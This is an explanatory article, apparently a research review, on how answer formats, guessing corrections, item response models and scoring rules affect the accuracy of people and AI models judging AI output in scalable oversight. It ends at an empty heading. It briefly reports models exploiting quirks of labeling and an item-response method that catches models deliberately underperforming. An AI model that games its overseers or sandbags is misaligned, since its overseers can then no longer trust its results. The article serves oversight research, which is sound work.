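# Selecting or generating answers: how question format affects the accuracy of people and models overseeing AI

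## Ways to ask an overseer for a judgment

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual definition comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which considers systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

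The overseer, or judge, is the person or model whose verdict developers use to evaluate or train an AI system. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare pairs of outputs. Developers use those preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which then guides the training of the AI itself (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, 2026). A mistaken preference can therefore affect answers that no annotator saw. Verdicts also serve as safety checks. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgments at every stage, from curating the training data to auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use.

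These verdicts are often wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of items. Claude Sonnet, an AI model, was right on 65.3% of the same items. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so neither figure estimates how accurate overseers are in general, but the tasks resemble the work overseers are meant to do.

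### One question in five formats

One question with a definite answer is how likely you are to roll at least one six in four rolls of a fair die. The chance of rolling no sixes is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, so the chance of rolling at least one is about 52%. One might put this question to an overseer in the following ways.

| Format | What the overseer sees besides the question | What the overseer gives back |
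|---|---|---|
| Pick between two | 52%, 67% | One of the two |
| Pick among four | 17%, 48%, 52%, 67% | One of the four |
| Accept or reject | 67% | "Right" or "wrong" |
| Score | 67%, with the working | A number from 1 to 5 |
| Write an answer | Nothing | A figure |

Each wrong figure comes from a recognisable mistake. Adding one sixth four times gives 67%, forgetting the last subtraction gives 48%, and 17% is the chance for a single roll.

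In selection, the overseer picks one answer from a given set. Usually one of the options is guaranteed to be right, and the wrong ones are called distractors. This guarantee can let an overseer find the right answer without calculating it. Suppose the question is how likely four rolls of a die are to include at least one six. An overseer who can't do the calculation may still notice that adding the four chances counts outcomes with several sixes more than once, so the true figure must be below 67%. If the only options are 52% and 67%, the answer must be 52%. If the options are 17%, 48%, 52% and 67%, the same observation rules out only 67%. The overseer can also rule out 17% as too low for four rolls, but choosing between 48% and 52% still requires the calculation.

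Verification means deciding whether a single given answer is right, with no such guarantee. If the same overseer sees only 52%, the observation about 67% doesn't help, because many wrong figures are also below 67%. Generation means producing an answer from the question alone.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put these differences in terms of sets. Let Q be a question and A the set of all its correct answers. Then:

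- generation takes Q and has to produce some response R that belongs to A;
- verification takes Q and R and has to decide whether R belongs to A;
- selection takes Q, one member of A and some distractors from outside A, and has to separate the one from the others.

Selection is the only format in which the input is certain to contain a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues show an exam-style question that the model DeepSeek v3 answers correctly when given options to choose from, but incorrectly when it has to write its own answer without seeing them. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that picking the right option doesn't guarantee the model could have produced the answer.

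A score carries more information than a yes or no, but somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a judgment of whether an answer is right. A score for overall quality can also mix correctness with other things. An overseer might give the 67% answer a 3 because the working is clear and only one step fails. In the InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers first scored each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality, then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt. They were encouraged to declare ties where two outputs seemed about equally good. A ranking of five outputs without ties is equivalent to ten pairwise choices.

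*EvoRS* (2026) lists other variants used as training rewards, including pairwise winners, rankings of a whole set, the best of several candidates and deductions for each flaw found. Pairwise choice has remained popular for practical reasons. It is simple to ask for, and *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that assessors judging how relevant documents are to a search agree with one another more when they compare two documents than when they grade each separately. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because assessors who make the same mistake will agree on the same wrong answer.

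### Who wrote the answers on offer

An overseer choosing between 52% and 67% has the same task whether a teacher or an AI wrote the two figures. The source does affect how likely the options are to include a right answer and what the wrong answers look like.

Test authors can make sure that exactly one option is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, built two-option tasks from existing multiple-choice questions by keeping the correct answer and one other option drawn at random. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people have not heard much about.

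In RLHF, the AI being trained typically writes the answers that the annotator compares. Both answers may be right, or both wrong, and the annotator may still have to pick one. The annotator is then selecting an answer without the guarantee that makes selection easier, which is that exactly one option is right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, acknowledges that its comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs are similar.

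Shi and colleagues tested a version of this in which accuracy could be measured. Their model proposed up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and a human rater chose the final answer. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not defer to its top-ranked answer. On some items, that answer was wrong but another candidate was right. Among raters who chose from the list on these items, only 11% picked the right candidate on a dataset about deception and 16% on a dataset about values. Picking at random among three candidates would have done better. This subset includes only items where the model's top-ranked answer was wrong, and many of them are presumably hard for people too. Still, the raters seem to have favoured the same wrong answers that the model ranked highest, a problem that a randomly chosen distractor would not reproduce.

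Finally, overseers can write the answers themselves, though even this format can work differently in practice than it was designed to. In another arm of the same study, the model split each task into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the human. On a set of questions about world cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters who were supposed to supply missing answers spent most of their time checking the model's.

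### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a judge less capable than either debater could still reach the right verdict, because each debater has reason to expose the other's mistakes. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and nobody argues the other side before the judge decides. Some versions let the judge question the consultant.

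Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate. In the assigned version that Kenton and colleagues ran, the consultant defends the correct answer in one run and the incorrect answer in another, regardless of which it would choose. They intend this as a worst case for RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose, and in open debate, one of the debaters does. The distinction matters because overseeing a system that is forced to defend an answer it would reject is different from overseeing one that is mistaken.

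Debate and consultancy determine what the judge hears, but not what kind of verdict the judge gives. Kenton and colleagues had judges choose between two fixed answers. Carro and colleagues did the same, and also asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used verification instead. One model wrote and defended an answer, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct.

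Nearly everything known about these protocols comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols like these in production.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and an overseer accepts or rejects each answer.

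| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 63 | 7 (false negatives) | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 (false positives) | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, which here is (63 + 18)/100, or 81%. A false positive is a wrong answer that the overseer accepts. This overseer accepts 12 of the 30 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is 40%. A false negative is a right answer that the overseer rejects. It rejects 7 of the 70 right answers, so its false negative rate is 10%.

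An overseer who accepts every answer without reading it catches no errors, yet accuracy drops only to 70%. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. It is based on the precision and recall of each verdict. Precision is the share of answers receiving the verdict that deserved it, and recall is the share of answers deserving the verdict that received it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 for "right" and F1 for "wrong". The careful overseer in the table gets 0.87 for "right" and 0.65 for "wrong", an average of 0.76. The one who accepts everything gets 0.82 and 0, an average of 0.41. The gap between them is 11 points in accuracy and 35 points in macro-F1.

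The two errors also have different consequences. Elasky and colleagues point out that in training, a false positive rewards a model for flawed reasoning, while a false negative only withholds a reward the model had earned. The difference can be greater in a safety check, where a false negative may mean that sound code waits for another review, and a false positive may mean that dangerous code goes into use.

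When a judge must select between two answers and exactly one is right, every mistake means both accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. An experiment in this format can measure accuracy, but not whether the same judge, shown one answer at a time, would tend to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

### School tests and oversight tasks

Much of what researchers know about answer formats comes from educational testing, and oversight experiments often borrow their questions from exams. But a teacher already knows the answers to an exam and uses it to assess the student answering, whereas a developer uses an overseer's verdict to assess the AI.

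Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams for high-school, undergraduate and professional students, along with an AI assistant that was often right and often wrong. The experiment needed participants who knew less than the assistant, to mimic people overseeing a more capable system. One of the five participants scored 84% without any help, against 57% for the other four, and beat the model's best result. In a school, this would be the top student, but Bowman and colleagues left the participant out of the results because someone who already knows the answers cannot stand in for an overseer who does not.

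If students can find the right option because it is longer than the others, the test has failed to measure their knowledge. An overseer who uses the same trick still gives a correct verdict, but there is good reason to doubt that the trick will keep working when the AI writes the answers. Unlike exam distractors, which do not change in response to the students who fall for them, a model in training changes in response to verdicts. If annotators favour long answers, training will tend to produce long answers, whether or not they are right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* notes that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process.

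A finding about students may not carry over to overseers, and a judge's score on exam questions may not predict how well the same judge will do on answers from an AI. The question to ask is how changing the format affects accuracy when the judge and the problem stay the same.

The format of a question seems to affect an overseer's judgment. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), the same AI judges were much easier to sway with an irrelevant feature when they compared two answers than when they scored each answer alone. The effect is hard to measure properly. Raw accuracies are not comparable across formats, because a blind guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Studies that differ in format also tend to differ in other ways. Kenton and colleagues' judges chose between answers from existing datasets, Elasky and colleagues' judges ruled on answers that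 a model had just written, and the two teams used different models and problems. Any of these differences could explain a gap between their results.

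## The same test question with and without answer options

Researchers can isolate the effect of answer options by asking the same question with and without them. Either the same people answer both versions, or each version goes to a random half of the group. Test researchers call the two versions stem-equivalent because they share a stem, the part of the question that comes before any options.

Answer options can change the level of scores (how many questions people get right) and the ranking (who does better than whom). Suppose three students score 40, 50 and 60 out of 100 when they write their own answers, and 60, 70 and 80 when they choose from options. Every score is 20 points higher but the order is the same, so a university deciding whom to admit could use either test. The test with options would mislead someone who wants to know whether the weakest student can answer most questions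 unaided.

### How much options raise scores

Much of the recent evidence comes from medical schools, where examiners worry that multiple-choice questions are unrealistic because patients do not arrive with a list of possible diagnoses. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) asked 266 medical students the same 15 clinical questions twice. The students first typed an answer of one to three words, then chose from a list, and they could not go back. More students were right with the list on all 15 questions. On a question about a blood sample from a patient with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, 141 students wrote the correct answer and another 113 chose it from the list. The difference was larger for a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. Only 42 students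 wrote that they would test for ketones, and another 165 picked that test from the list.

Everyone in this pilot wrote answers first, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try. To address this, Sam, Field and colleagues (2018), in *Very-short-answer questions*, randomised the order in which 299 students took a 60-question test in both formats. Of these students, 155 wrote their answers first and 144 saw the options first. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (van Wijk, Janse and colleagues, 2023) reports that written scores in that study were again significantly lower, averaging 52.4% against 69.7% with options.

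Almost all the evidence had come from a single research group with long practice in writing such questions, so Van Wijk and colleagues ran their own randomised comparison with 375 Dutch students. They found the following average scores.

| Course | Order | Written answers | With options |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Written first | 57.0% | 75.4% |
| First year | Options first | 72.3% | 71.2% |
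| Second year | Written first | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| Second year | Options first | 58.4% | 70.0% |

The fairest comparison uses only the format each group saw first. In that comparison, answer options raised scores by 14 points in the first-year course (57.0% to 71.2%) and by 18 points in the second-year course (51.6% to 70.0%). The second-year questions were worded identically in both formats, but some of the first-year questions were not.

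The largest study, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), had 1,417 volunteers from 20 UK medical schools answer 50 questions, first in writing and then with five options. Scores were 21 points higher with options. Everyone wrote first, so the difference includes any benefit from a second try, which is probably small. When students in the Dutch study answered with options, those who had already written answers to the same questions scored only 4 points higher in one course, and 3 points higher in the other, than those new to the questions.

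Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) pooled six groups of students from three studies, 1,191 people in all, in their meta-analysis *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*. They measured the gap in standard deviations so that they could compare tests with different spreads of scores. In the Dutch second-year course, for example, the standard deviation was about 22 points, so the gap of 18.4 points was about 0.85 standard deviations. Across all six groups, written scores were 0.52 standard deviations lower than multiple-choice scores, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher). In one of the three studies, students had scored about one standard deviation higher on written answers. Without that study, written scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower (interval from 0.70 to 1.01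 lower).

Sher and colleagues rate this second result as high certainty, which seems generous because it depends on leaving out the study that disagrees. The remaining five groups also come from only two teams, the Dutch team and Potter and Mclachlan (2025), whose *Assessing medical knowledge* compared parallel exams over three years and found that written answers earned lower marks and took longer. The excluded study's investigators marked the written answers by hand and may have been lenient, which is some reason to distrust it, but every comparison of this kind has that problem because a written score always depends partly on what the marker accepts. A better reason to believe that options raise scores is that both randomised studies and the large UK study found gaps of similar size, and only one of them is in the pool.

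### Positive and negative cueing

A change in the average score doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Answer options can lead someone to the right answer, which is called positive cueing, or away from it, which is called negative cueing. Researchers count both by comparing each person's answers to the same question with and without the options. Here is an invented example with 100 students and one question.

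| | Right with options | Wrong with options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in writing | 45 | 5 (negative cueing) | 50 |
| Wrong in writing | 25 (positive cueing) | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The score rises from 50% to 70%. This 20-point gain is the positive cueing minus the negative cueing (25 − 5), but 30 students' answers changed between right and wrong (25 + 5). The same gain could come from 20 students improving and none getting worse, or from 40 improving and 20 getting worse.

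Researchers report positive cueing as a percentage either of all answers or of only the answers that were wrong in writing, and the two are easy to confuse. The 25 students are 25% of everyone, but 50% of those who answered wrongly in writing. Van Wijk and colleagues use the first percentage. Among students who wrote first, the median student showed positive cueing on 20% of the first-year questions and 20.8% of the second-year ones, which is five questions in each course. The 42.7% in the 2019 UK study is the second percentage, and it is well above the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options.

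These results are closer than they look. Dutch second-year students who wrote first got 48.4% of their written answers wrong, and 20.8 is 43% of 48.4. The same calculation for the first-year course gives 47%. Both percentages are rough because they divide a median by an average, but they suggest that students given options on a typical medical exam correct a little under half of their wrong written answers. The share varies widely between questions. In the 2016 pilot, 165 of the 224 students who had not written down the ketone test (74%) chose it from the list, and 113 of the 125 who had missed the question about the blood sample (90%) got it right with the list.

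Negative cueing was much rarer. Among the Dutch students who wrote their answers first, the median student got one question right in writing and then wrong with options. But on one first-year question, negative cueing affected 38.5% of the students who saw the options first.

Neither count measures only the effect of the options. Some students who improve have guessed correctly, and van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for this. Some of those who get worse may have misread the question or tapped the wrong option. When the options come first, a student who picks the wrong one and later writes the right answer may just have had more time to think.

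### What people carry over from the options

In the Dutch first-year course, students who had seen the options first answered 72.3% of the written questions correctly, compared with 57.0% for students who had not. Among those who had seen the options, the gap between the two formats disappeared. In the second-year course, seeing the options first raised written scores by only 7 points, and it is not clear why the two courses differ so much. Sam and colleagues also found a smaller gap in the group that saw the options first.

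The most likely explanation is that students remembered the options and wrote them down. To measure what people can do unaided, an experimenter therefore has to ask them the question before showing them any answers.

Students could carry over wrong options in the same way. Someone who picked 67% as the chance of rolling at least one six in four rolls might well write 67% when the question comes up again. In these studies, that would count as a wrong written answer like any other, so we can't tell from the scores how often it happens. If it happens, it could be a bigger problem for overseers than for students, who usually get their exams back with corrections. An overseer may judge many related answers from one model without learning which were wrong.

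### Whether options change the ranking

Researchers usually measure whether two tests rank people alike by the correlation between their scores. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, as with the three students at the start of this section. It is 0 when there is no linear relationship. Adding 20 points to everyone's score doesn't change the correlation.

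Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, took two sets of questions in mathematical reasoning and two in verbal comprehension, and turned each set into three tests. Students wrote their own answers in the first, answered ordinary multiple-choice questions in the second, and crossed out the options they believed to be wrong in the third, a format named after the psychologist Clyde Coombs. All 199 eighth-grade students took all 12 tests. Traub and Fisher asked whether tests with the same content measured the same ability. Their definition of "the same" allowed for differences in scale and random error, so two tests could count as equivalent even if one was much harder.

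All three formats passed in mathematics, but in verbal comprehension the written test measured something different from both tests with options. Traub and Fisher also looked for underlying abilities that would explain the pattern of scores across the 12 tests, and found five. The two major ones were mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Only one of the other three resembled an effect of format, and only weakly.

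Later reviews mostly agree. The largest of the older ones is Michael Rodriguez's 2003 synthesis of 67 studies. *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* (2014) reports its average correlation between scores on the two formats as 0.92 across 21 studies that used the same question stems in both, and 0.85 across 35 studies that used different questions. *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (2023) reports a pooled figure of 0.67 from the same synthesis, which it describes as uncorrected.

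The higher figures presumably include a correction for measurement error. No test ranks people perfectly consistently, and that inconsistency lowers the correlation between any two tests, even if they measure exactly the same thing. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a test ranks people. In the Dutch first-year course, it was 0.74 for written answers and 0.57 for multiple choice. Two tests with those reliabilities would have an observed correlation of √(0.74 × 0.57), or 0.65, even if the true correlation were 1. With the second-year reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.83, the maximum would be 0.85. A corrected correlation of 0.92 therefore means that the two formats measure nearly the same ability, but a student's score on one short test may still not accurately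 predict the score on the other.

Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) found similar results when they compared multiple-choice and written-answer questions in two international school surveys, one of reading and one of mathematics. German pupils' scores in both formats correlated with their school grades at about 0.5, and the correlations for the two formats differed by no more than 0.02. In reading, multiple-choice questions were more precise for average readers, while written-answer questions were more precise for very weak and very strong ones.

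In the medical studies, tests with written answers were slightly better at ranking test-takers. They were more reliable than multiple-choice tests in the 2018 trial (0.91 against 0.85) and in both Dutch courses. They also had better discrimination, meaning that success on one question correlated more strongly with success on the others. This may be partly because lucky guesses add noise to multiple-choice scores.

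Medical educators have long disagreed about how much question format matters. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* (2023) contrasts two positions. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten concluded from a review of earlier research that format affects what a test measures less than people tend to assume. The other position, from the 2016 pilot, is that written questions would test the abilities of a future doctor and not skill at passing exams. The evidence on how students rank supports the first position, and the evidence on how high they score supports the second. The two are compatible as long as nobody treats a multiple-choice score as the share of questions a student could answer without options.

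### How options help

Answer options help partly because they let students recognise an answer instead of recalling it, which means retrieving it without seeing it. A student may fail to recall the name of a disease but recognise it in a list. The two skills are not entirely separate, however. Sher and colleagues point out that both formats require retrieval from memory, and that options mainly reduce how much a student has to produce unprompted. Traub and Fisher gave their students separate tests of recall and recognition memory, hoping to explain the minor differences between formats, but the scores did not correlate with those differences as expected.

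Options can also clarify the question. When asked how to investigate suspected ketoacidosis, some students may have written a sensible test other than the one the examiners had in mind. The list shows them what kind of answer the examiners want. Some of what looks like recognition of the right answer could therefore come from understanding the question better.

In mathematics, students can often use the options to avoid solving the problem directly. Suppose the question is how many rolls of a die it takes for the chance of at least one six to exceed 50%, and the options are 3, 4, 6 and 9. Solving for the number of rolls takes logarithms, but a student who doesn't know them can test the options instead. Three rolls give a 42% chance and four give 52%, so the answer is 4.

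But students can do much the same without a list, by trying 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. In *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve Stem-Equivalent … SAT-Mathematics Items*, Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996) studied how people of varying ability solved word problems from the SAT, the US college admissions test. Even without options, people often estimated a plausible answer and checked it against the question, a strategy usually associated with multiple choice. This helps to explain why format had little effect on many problems.

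On the problems where format had a large effect, the options often left out the mistakes that people actually made. Someone who adds the chance of a six on each of four rolls and gets 67%, then finds only 17%, 48%, 52% and 83% on the list, knows they made a mistake and can try again. Bennett and colleagues call this unintended feedback. If 67% is on the list, the same person may choose it and move on. Bennett and colleagues also found that a list without the common mistakes let people pick the right answer from a rough estimate.

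The size of the benefit therefore depends on who supplied the wrong options and how well they anticipated people's mistakes. An AI whose mistakes resemble the overseer's would give little of this feedback. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study may have been in that position, since they mostly failed to pick the right candidate when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong.

Bennett and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice questions like theirs generally measure about the same thing as written ones. They also found that format affected individual problems more than the test as a whole. Format is therefore a bigger concern for anyone who relies on the answer to a single problem than for a college that uses total scores.

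### From ranking students to relying on verdicts

A high correlation between formats is useful to a developer hiring human raters. A developer who wants the best ten of a hundred applicants will probably select many of the same people with a multiple-choice test as with a written one. The multiple-choice test will work less well if the applicants are about equally able, because measurement error can easily hide small differences in ability.

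The correlation does not show whether individual verdicts stay the same. Suppose that on a 25-question test, adding options makes every rater gain five questions and lose one, roughly the medians for the Dutch first-year students who wrote first. Every total rises by four, so the correlation between the formats is exactly 1. Yet each rater has switched between right and wrong on six questions, and the totals don't show which six. In oversight, each of those could be a separate decision about whether to reward an AI's answer or let its code into use.

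Although positive cueing is a nuisance to examiners, it is useful to developers if it also occurs when an overseer judges real AI output. Potter and Mclachlan make a similar point about medicine, where real settings also offer cues.

But options can lead an overseer to the right answer only if they include it, and an AI that proposes several answers may get them all wrong. Suppose an overseer, like the students in the invented table, is right 50% of the time when writing an answer and 70% of the time when choosing from a list that includes the right one. If the overseer has to choose from the list, they will always be wrong when the right answer is missing. If a share *p* of the lists include the right answer, overall accuracy is 0.7 × *p*, which is below 50% when *p* is less than about 71%. So if more than about 29% of the lists lack the right answer, this overseer would do better to ignore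 the lists and write an answer.

That threshold is based on the assumption that the overseer finds all the questions equally hard. But the questions the AI gets wrong are probably harder for the overseer too, so when the list is no use, the overseer would write a correct answer less often than assumed.

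## How guessing affects measured accuracy

Some people who pick the right option guessed. The chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Test researchers have long used a formula to correct scores for lucky guesses. The formula is easy to apply to overseers' scores, but it relies on an assumption about guessing that is often false.

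### The correction for guessing

Suppose a judge knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest. The judge gets all of the known answers right and 1/*m* of the others, so the observed accuracy *p* is:

p = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for *k* gives the correction:

k = (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

The top of the fraction is how far the judge scored above chance, and the bottom is how far above chance a perfect judge would score. The table applies the formula in both directions.

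| Options | Share known, if accuracy is 70% | Accuracy, if the judge knows 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 46% |

The last column describes a single judge whose accuracy falls by 24 points with no change in knowledge.

Examiners usually work with counts instead of shares. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives the standard formula as the number right minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number wrong and C is the number of options. On a five-option test, a student with 25 right answers, 12 wrong and 13 blank scores 25 − 12/4, or 22. The subtraction removes the 3 or so lucky guesses expected alongside 12 unlucky ones. If a student leaves no blanks, dividing this score by the number of questions gives *k*.

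The formula can fit real averages well. In *Item statistics derived from three-option versions of multiple-choice questions*, Loudon and Macias-Muñoz (2018) randomly gave physiology students versions of the same 138 questions with three, four or five options. The students got 84%, 82% and 80% right. If 76% of students knew the answer to a typical question and the rest guessed blindly, the formula would predict 84%, 82% and 81%.

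The correction also magnifies sampling error. If a judge gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right, the standard error of that accuracy is about 4.6 points. Because the formula divides by one half, the standard error of *k* is twice as large, about 9 points. A small experiment with two-option questions can therefore easily miss a real difference in what two judges know.

### Corrected scores and uncorrected labels

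Correcting a total score for guessing is enough for an examiner who wants to know how much a student knows. It isn't enough for a developer who trains an AI on a judge's verdicts, because the individual verdicts need to be right and the correction doesn't change them. A judge with 70% accuracy on two-option questions might know 40 answers in every 100 and guess the other 60. About 30 of those guesses will be wrong, and the developer can't tell which.

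Two judges can have the same accuracy, and the same score after correcting for guessing, but do different amounts of harm in training. Suppose each gets 30 of 100 labels wrong. If one judge's errors come from random guessing, the judge still picks the right answer 70% of the time over many similar cases, so training can still push the AI in the right direction. But if the other judge makes the same mistake whenever a certain kind of question comes up, training will teach the AI that mistake.

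### Partial knowledge and false beliefs

People often know something about a question without knowing the answer. In the dice question with four options, an overseer who can rule out 17% and 67% but can't do the calculation will guess between 48% and 52% and be right half the time. Over many such questions, the formula gives a *k* of (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third, even though the overseer knew none of the answers. For this reason, Frary warns against reading a corrected score as an estimate of what someone would score without options. Positive cueing in the medical studies was well above what blind guessing would produce, which also suggests that people were using partial knowledge.

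False beliefs distort the correction in the other direction, making it underestimate what a judge knows. Suppose a judge choosing between two options knows 30% of the answers, believes the wrong answer on 20% and guesses on the remaining 50%. Half the guesses are right, so accuracy is 30% + 25%, or 55%, and the formula gives a *k* of 0.10 instead of 0.30. A judge with more false beliefs than knowledge would score below chance and have a negative *k*. Some judges in debate experiments do start below chance.

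Partial knowledge and false beliefs can also cancel out, so a formula that fits the average well, as in the physiology exam, doesn't show that students were guessing blindly.

### Guessing in item response models

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question. The three-parameter model allows for guessing:

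P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The lower limit *c* is the chance of success for someone with very little ability. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability is two units below the question's difficulty has a 34% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 62.5% when ability equals difficulty and 91% when ability is two units above it.

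The model is closely related to the classical correction. If we call the last fraction *k*, the right-hand side becomes k + (1 − k)c, where *k* depends on the person and the question, and *c* replaces the classical 1/*m*. The value of *c* will be above 1/*m* if even the weakest test-takers can rule out a distractor, and below it if a distractor attracts them.

Researchers who apply the model to AI systems treat *c* in different ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets it to one over the number of options, as if the worst models guessed at random. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) defines it more broadly, as any success that doesn't depend on knowledge. The broader definition seems safer, because *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions that a language model's lower limit may come from memorised questions,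 a preference for certain answers or the way the prompt is written. Including *c* improved results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the strictest version of the test estimated ability more accurately without *c*, but needed 198 questions instead of 70.

Item response models also use information about which questions someone gets right. A competent judge should get most easy questions right and miss some hard ones, whereas a blind guesser will do about equally well on both. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used departures from the expected pattern to look for models that were underperforming on purpose. They caught 90% of runs in which a model underperformed only on certain categories of question, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The method worked less well when a model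 underperformed in every category, because it looked like a weaker model. A similar check might identify judges who guess on some topics.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners can also try to discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. Under the standard rule for a question with *m* options, a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 1/(*m* − 1) of a point. With four options, a blind guess has a 1/4 chance of gaining a point and a 3/4 chance of losing a third of one, so it gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out one option gains an average of 1/9 of a point by guessing among the other three.

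The larger the penalty for a wrong answer, the more confident a judge must be for answering to be worthwhile. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns none and a wrong answer loses *x* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *x*/(1 + *x*). A developer who wants verdicts only from judges who are at least 90% sure could set the penalty at nine points.

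Frary reports that penalizing wrong answers in schools has generally had minimal and inconsistent benefits. Some students leave questions blank even when they could rule out an option, and so lose points they would probably have gained. In several studies, students who went back to questions they had skipped did better than chance, although one large study concluded that they did not. Students with false beliefs, however, benefit from being reluctant to guess. If nobody leaves a question blank, the penalty doesn't change how students rank.

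Blanks are more useful than guesses in oversight, because a developer can leave those cases out of training or send them to another judge. On 100 two-option questions, a judge who knows 40 of the answers would ideally return 40 correct labels and 60 blanks, instead of guessing on the other 60 and making about 30 mistakes. But a judge with partial knowledge would also leave blanks where a guess would have been right, for example, 65% of the time, and the developer would lose the information in those guesses.

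### Confidence reports

Asking judges how confident they are preserves partial knowledge, but it is difficult to get them to report their confidence honestly. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty because people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

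Suppose a judge believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the squared difference between report and outcome. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 1 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. In general, for a belief *q* and a report *r*, the expected penalty is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is smallest when *r* = *q*. The absolute difference between report and outcome is not a proper penalty, because the judge in this example would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

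Judges with the same accuracy can also have different Brier scores. Suppose two judges are each right on 70% of two-option questions. The first is certain of 40% of the answers, correctly, and has no idea about the rest. If this judge reports probabilities of 1 and 0.5 for these two groups, the average penalty is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. The second is 70% sure of every answer and has an average penalty of 0.21. A developer could train on only the first judge's certain verdicts, but couldn't sort the second judge's verdicts this way because they all have the same confidence.

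A proper scoring rule rewards judges for reporting their confidence honestly, but an honest judge can still be confidently wrong. Developers also need the right answers to calculate the penalty, so in practice they score judges on questions with known answers and hope that the judges' confidence is equally reliable on the rest.

### How many options to offer

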